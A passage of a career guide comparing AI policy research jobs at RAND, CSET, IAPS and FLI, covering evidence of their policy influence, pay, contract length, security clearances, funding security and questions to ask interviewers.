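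Outside groups have had more trouble reaching the Pentagon since mid-2025. In July 2025, the department suspended officials' participation in think tank and research events while it checked whether each event fit its values, according to The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tightened restrictions on outside engagements that September, complaining that past engagements had favored certain types of institutions.

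By April 2026 senior officials had attended some think tank events again. But in late February the Pentagon ended nearly two dozen fellowships for senior officers at think tanks and universities, including Georgetown, according to The Washington Times (2026). A future administration could reverse these changes, but until then they probably favor RAND's federally funded centers, whose researchers meet Pentagon staff as part of a contract and don't need officials to accept conference invitations.

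### Four cases of possible influence

#### A sponsored study at RAND

After the delayed report on sexual assault, the Army's personnel chief asked the Arroyo Center to extend the analysis. This follow-up is unusually well documented, although it had nothing to do with AI. In *Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment in the U.S. Army*, Matthews, Morral and colleagues (2021) found that risk varied considerably between bases, commands and career fields, especially for women, and identified features of the groups at higher risk. The findings implied that prevention should be directed toward those groups.

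The U.S. Army's *Study Estimates Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Risk Across Army Installations* said the results would help shape the Army's prevention strategy and let commanders adapt local programs. The Army was also working with Arroyo to apply the findings. The request, the answer and the intended use are therefore on record. The Army's statement does not show that it changed a particular program because of the study or that fewer soldiers were assaulted.

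#### Model security at RAND CAST

CAST's strongest example of influence is *Securing AI Model Weights*, the donor-funded 2024 report that set out five levels of security against theft. The report recommended that developers plan for stronger defenses as their models became more capable. In 2025 Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how much protection to give models with particular dangerous abilities.

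The link to RAND is strong because Google DeepMind named it as the source of the scale. But the company said it was referring to the principles behind RAND's levels, not the specific protective measures in the report. Recommending a level of security also does not prove that a company has reached it. This was influence over a company, and no government had to approve it.

#### CSET and chip export controls

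CSET began studying export controls soon after it opened in 2019, when AI policy was still a niche subject. By early 2021 its analyst Saif Khan was recommending that the United States and its allies restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. CSET's researchers testified to Congress about the value of hardware controls, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, became a technology and national security adviser to the president, and Khan also went to work at the White House.

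In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, announced their own restrictions the following year. Together, these controls resembled CSET's proposal, and people from CSET had been in a position to explain it to the decision-makers.

That is good evidence that CSET contributed, but the controls might have appeared without it. The first Trump administration had already cut off particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, and a national commission on AI had also recommended limits on chipmaking equipment. 80,000 Hours also isn't a neutral source, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for most of CSET's early work. *The US AI policy landscape* notes that President Trump rolled back the broad controls in 2025.

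#### FLI's campaigns

No leading developer announced the pause proposed in FLI's 2023 letter. The letter got a great deal of attention, which may have made politicians more willing to discuss AI risks, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, released four months earlier.

FLI has a stronger claim to influence in Brussels. From 2021 it urged EU lawmakers to cover general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks, in the AI Act. The final law covers them, but ChatGPT's release during the negotiations gave lawmakers a strong reason to do so even without FLI's urging. IAPS's influence is harder to judge because some of its advice is private, and even a successful private briefing may leave no public evidence.

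### Why influence is hard to measure

A sponsor may know little about the effects of the research it funds. The Department of Defense requires annual reviews of its centers' technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness, but a center could do well on all four even if officials never acted on its recommendations. GAO has pressed the department on this, and the department agreed to have sponsors report on the centers' effectiveness at an annual meeting.

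RAND's own accounts of its influence need careful reading. Its 2021 annual report on Arroyo ended project summaries with an "expected impact", which is a forecast. RAND's *Saving the Government Money* is more precise and separates three kinds of savings: those the government has achieved, those that would follow if it took RAND's advice, and those that RAND's independent checks helped make possible. Only money already saved is evidence of a result, and even then the agency might have found the saving without RAND.

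The effect of AI policy research can seldom be measured with a figure like money saved. Several experts consulted by 80,000 Hours warned that much research on AI governance may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear, and when a government does adopt a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a given paper made any difference. It can be just as hard to tell whether the policy was good.

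## How to compare job offers

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists RAND, CSET and IAPS among organizations whose research it considers especially likely to improve AI governance. It does not list FLI. FLI's focus on campaigns may be the reason, although the list includes two groups that do advocacy, the Center for AI Safety and the Secure AI Project. 80,000 Hours also warns that the list is incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence against FLI.

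Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, RAND, CSET and IAPS, and is itself on the list. 80,000 Hours discloses its relationship with Coefficient Giving, and its advice may well be right. But an applicant should not count its recommendation and a Coefficient Giving grant as two independent signs that an employer is good.

### Career capital and timing

For newcomers, 80,000 Hours gives the most weight to career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help them get later jobs. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, junior think tank researchers sometimes affect policy directly, but career capital is usually the bigger benefit. It suggests asking whom you would meet in a job, what you would learn about policymaking, which skills you would develop, and how much the job would impress a later employer.

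By that test, a good first job doesn't have to be about AI. An analyst on an Army recruiting study would meet officers and learn how the Army makes decisions. Someone at IAPS would probably meet fewer officers but might finish the year with public papers on AI to show the next employer.

Timing can favor independent organizations. 80,000 Hours advises people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years to move into AI work sooner. It also recommends preparing for policy windows, the short periods when an issue gets attention and officials are ready to act. Donor-funded teams can usually change subject faster when a window opens, because they don't need a sponsor's approval. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) also advises against slow prerequisites such as PhDs if key decisions may come soon. That advice fits badly with RAND's traditional research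 posts, which favor people who already have a PhD.

80,000 Hours does not say whether sponsored or self-chosen research is better for a newcomer. Its closest discussion is an older review, *Think tank research*, which notes only that RAND does contract research while most think tanks rely on philanthropy. The review, based on published sources and interviews with three think tank employees, describes junior analysts as having little choice of topic at first and often leaving after a few years. If that is still true, many newcomers will leave a donor-funded think tank before they benefit much from its freedom to choose questions.

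### Pay and length of appointment

RAND's AI policy jobs are often fixed-term. In *AI Policy Resident*, posted on April 3, 2026, RAND's CAST offered $110,900 to $183,300 a year for a three-year term that RAND may renew. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* offered the same pay and term.

In 2025, RAND advertised technical research jobs at TASP, since merged into CAST, for one year at a time and up to three years in total, saying the short term would create urgency. RAND's *AI Evaluations Research Associate* job had the same limits. A researcher on a one-year term may have to look for another job before their first long paper comes out. The longer 2026 terms are better for most newcomers, although CAST may still use one-year terms for some jobs.

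RAND also hires researchers without a fixed end date. For example, its early 2025 advertisement for an *Early/Mid-Level Researcher, Mathematics and Operations Research* covered national security, homeland security and social policy. For recent graduates, RAND advertised *Bachelor's Level Research Assistant* jobs starting in summer 2026.

| RAND post | Annual pay | Length | Minimum qualifications | US security clearance |
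|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy resident, CAST (2026) | $110,900–$183,300 | 3 years, renewable | PhD, master's and 3 years' experience, or bachelor's and 5 years | Ability to get one preferred |
| Technical AI policy researcher, TASP (2025) | $88,000–$145,200 | 1 year, renewable up to 3 | Master's, or bachelor's and 1 year | Ability to get one preferred |
| Mathematics and operations researcher (2025) | $100,000–$190,000 | No fixed end date | PhD strongly preferred; otherwise master's and 5 years, or bachelor's and 10 years | Ability to get one strongly preferred |
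| Research assistant (2026) | $50,600–$69,500 | Up to 3 years | Bachelor's | Ability to get one required for national security work |

At the associate level, CAST and RAND's traditional research jobs offer similar pay, so salary gives little reason to choose one over the other. CAST offered associates $110,900 to $152,500 in 2026, and RAND offered associate mathematicians $100,000 to $154,200 in 2025. Senior defense specialists can earn much more. The salary range for RAND's Astronautical Engineer, a space research post from May 2026, was $108,000 to $299,100.

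Many of RAND's salary ranges include "sabbatic pay", extra money that staff receive when they take vacation, so applicants should ask for the base salary before comparing offers. They should also ask CSET, IAPS and FLI to confirm in writing the base pay, end date, benefits, and any degree or citizenship requirement. The legal employer can matter too, because Georgetown's rules may affect a contract at CSET and Rethink Priorities' rules may affect one at IAPS.

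### Security clearances and citizenship

A security clearance lets its holder see classified information, and only US citizens can get one. 80,000 Hours considers it a valuable credential because it makes a person more competitive for other jobs that require one. Past drug use or foreign ties can make a clearance harder to get, and the process can take more than a year.

CAST's resident posts are open to people who can't get a clearance, but some of RAND's defense posts are not. RAND's *Indo-Pacific Economic Security Research Project Specialist III* (2025) required US citizenship and the ability to get a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence.

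Only an employer or agency can request a security clearance, and the work must require it, so a CAST resident who does only unclassified research may leave without one. An applicant who wants a clearance can ask whether RAND expects to request one in the first year.

Noncitizens may do better at a donor-funded organization or in a CAST post that does not require a clearance. They should also give less weight to promises about later government jobs. Most federal roles require citizenship, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*.

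### How secure the funding is

In July 2026, RAND's National Defense Research Institute received a $452.5 million task order (an order for work under a larger contract). That is more than five times what RAND earned in fiscal year 2025 from the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies, so the institute probably has several years of work ahead. But the amount of a task order is often a maximum, and the government can commit the money in stages as Congress passes budgets.

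If a sponsor cancels a study, a RAND analyst can look for work on another team. But even researchers whose jobs have no fixed end date need projects to pay for their time. A broad cut in defense research funding would leave many of them competing for the same work.

Donor-funded organizations have a similar problem because several of their donors made money from technology and invested in AI. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, both invested early in Anthropic. If AI companies lost much of their value, donors might cut grants to several think tanks at once. Someone who lost a job at IAPS might then find that CSET and CAST had stopped hiring too.

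A general funding shortage does not look imminent, because the largest AI safety funders expected to give much more in 2026 than in 2025, but a single employer can still run short. IAPS's two-year grant from 2025 will run out in about 2027 unless the donor renews it, so anyone starting now should ask what funding would follow. FLI's reserve gives it more time to replace a lost donor. CAST staff may be able to move to sponsored projects elsewhere in RAND, and a clearance would make this easier.

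Job security depends on funding and the employer's renewal record as well as the contract's end date. A three-year job funded by a grant with ten months left may be less secure than a one-year job at an organization that nearly always renews its staff. Applicants should ask whether the employer can end the appointment early if funding stops.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a sponsored study or a self-chosen paper would do more good. In this example, officials are more likely to adopt the sponsored study's advice, but the self-chosen paper addresses a more important question. The applicant can score each one by multiplying the chance that its advice is adopted by the value if it is. The numbers below are invented.

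| Project | Chance of adoption | Value if adopted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored study | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Self-chosen paper | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Self-chosen paper with better odds | 7% | 10 | 0.7 |

The two scores are equal when the paper has a 6% chance, so the sponsored study scores higher at 5% and lower at 7%. Nobody can estimate the odds that precisely in advance, so a researcher can't use this arithmetic to choose a job. But it shows that a small improvement in the researcher's access to officials could be worth more than a better topic.

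In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss, a former State Department official who runs a think tank on global energy poverty, described one way to improve a policy proposal's odds. He and a colleague helped design what became the US Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that finances projects in developing countries. When they first presented the proposal to Senator Bob Corker, he called it a terrible idea. They returned with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation his aide was suggesting improvements.

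Moss now often tests ideas privately with officials long before publishing them. He thinks research is irrelevant to officials unless it answers a question they already have. Researchers who follow his advice therefore give up some of the freedom that attracted them to self-chosen work. Their best projects may closely resemble sponsored studies, but with funding from a donor.

The scores also leave out what would have happened without the researcher. If RAND would have given the sponsored study to an equally good analyst, hiring this researcher may have added almost nothing to the result. A self-chosen question might otherwise have gone unstudied, which is an advantage for the paper, but the think tank might also have hired someone else with a similar idea.

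Bad advice can do harm. Suppose that one in four adopted papers on self-chosen topics does as much harm as a good one does good. The average value of adoption falls from 10 to 5, and the score of a paper with a 7% chance of adoption falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Sponsored studies can be wrong too, and their higher chance of adoption makes their mistakes more likely to become policy. 80,000 Hours warns that AI policy jobs inside government carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance work. Researchers who advise officials closely probably share some of that risk.

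Average scores don't reflect the risk that officials will adopt none of a researcher's work over several years. If each project's outcome were independent, someone who wrote four self-chosen papers, each with a 5% chance of adoption, would have an 81% chance that officials adopted none of them. For four sponsored studies with a 30% chance each, that risk would be 24%. Moss compares this kind of work to venture capital, where most investments fail and a few pay off.

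Career capital may matter more than any of these differences. Even if a project has no effect on policy, an analyst can meet people through it who later offer them a job, and the resulting paper can show that they write well. Someone early in their career could reasonably take the lower-scoring project if it came with a much better manager.

### Questions to ask an interviewer

Applicants can learn more from a team's recent projects than from general promises of independence or influence. These questions apply to every employer:

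- Who pays for this post, and when does the money run out?
- Who approved the team's last three projects, and did a junior researcher suggest any of them?
- What share of the team's finished work did it publish, and whose names were on it?
- How long did the last few reports take to come out after the researchers finished them?
- What happens to the person in this job when the grant or contract ends?

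Applicants need to ask the first question even at CAST. Donors support much of its work, but one of its 2026 job advertisements listed "supporting client engagement" as a duty, so some residents may spend part of their time working for clients.

A low share of published work is not always a bad sign. Most of Moss's policy work is one- or two-page private memos, each for a particular official. A newcomer who would spend most of their time on such memos should ask whether they would meet the officials who read them, because otherwise they may leave without publications or contacts.

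Moss also suggests asking an interviewer who has published an op-ed what they were trying to achieve with it. A good answer might name an official who called about it and say what that official changed. Admitting that nothing happened is also a good sign, since most attempts to change policy fail. Someone who can only say that the op-ed appeared in a famous newspaper may be confusing publicity with influence.

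Applicants can check an interviewer's answers about renewals and delays with former employees. For instance, if the interviewer says that RAND normally renews CAST residents, the applicant could ask a former employee how many of the last ten stayed and why the others left.

### Which answers should change the decision

An early-career generalist should care most about the manager, the chance to publish and the contacts the job offers. Who approved the last three projects matters less, because a junior researcher will have limited choice of projects almost anywhere. A sponsored job at RAND is a good option if it offers varied projects, regular meetings with officials and some public reports. It is a much weaker option if the team rarely publishes and junior staff never meet the client. A one-year post at a donor-funded organization is worth considering if the manager puts junior researchers'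 names on papers and the organization renews most contracts.

For a technical specialist, the main question is whether the job makes good use of their expertise. 80,000 Hours thinks technical knowledge matters more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. Moss is more skeptical, because policy staff can consult experts, and leading experts often lack the political knowledge to get their proposals adopted. A specialist should therefore ask who would turn their results into advice and take it to officials.

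Access to government data that outsiders can't see could justify publishing slowly and letting a sponsor choose the question. If the sponsored job offers no such data, and the last three reports took a year to come out, a CAST or IAPS post on the specialist's own subject is probably better. Specialists who could return to industry can also take more funding risk than most generalists.

An advocate needs to know what they may say in public. RAND is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to campaign for a law, however good the pay, because its rules don't allow staff to do this on the job. FLI is a better choice if the applicant already agrees with its positions and its managers can describe work that changed what lawmakers did. Before accepting an offer from FLI, an advocate should ask what happened the last time an employee disagreed with a campaign. If nobody can remember a case, an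 applicant who is still forming their views would be safer at CSET, provided its managers confirm that staff may still take positions under their own names.
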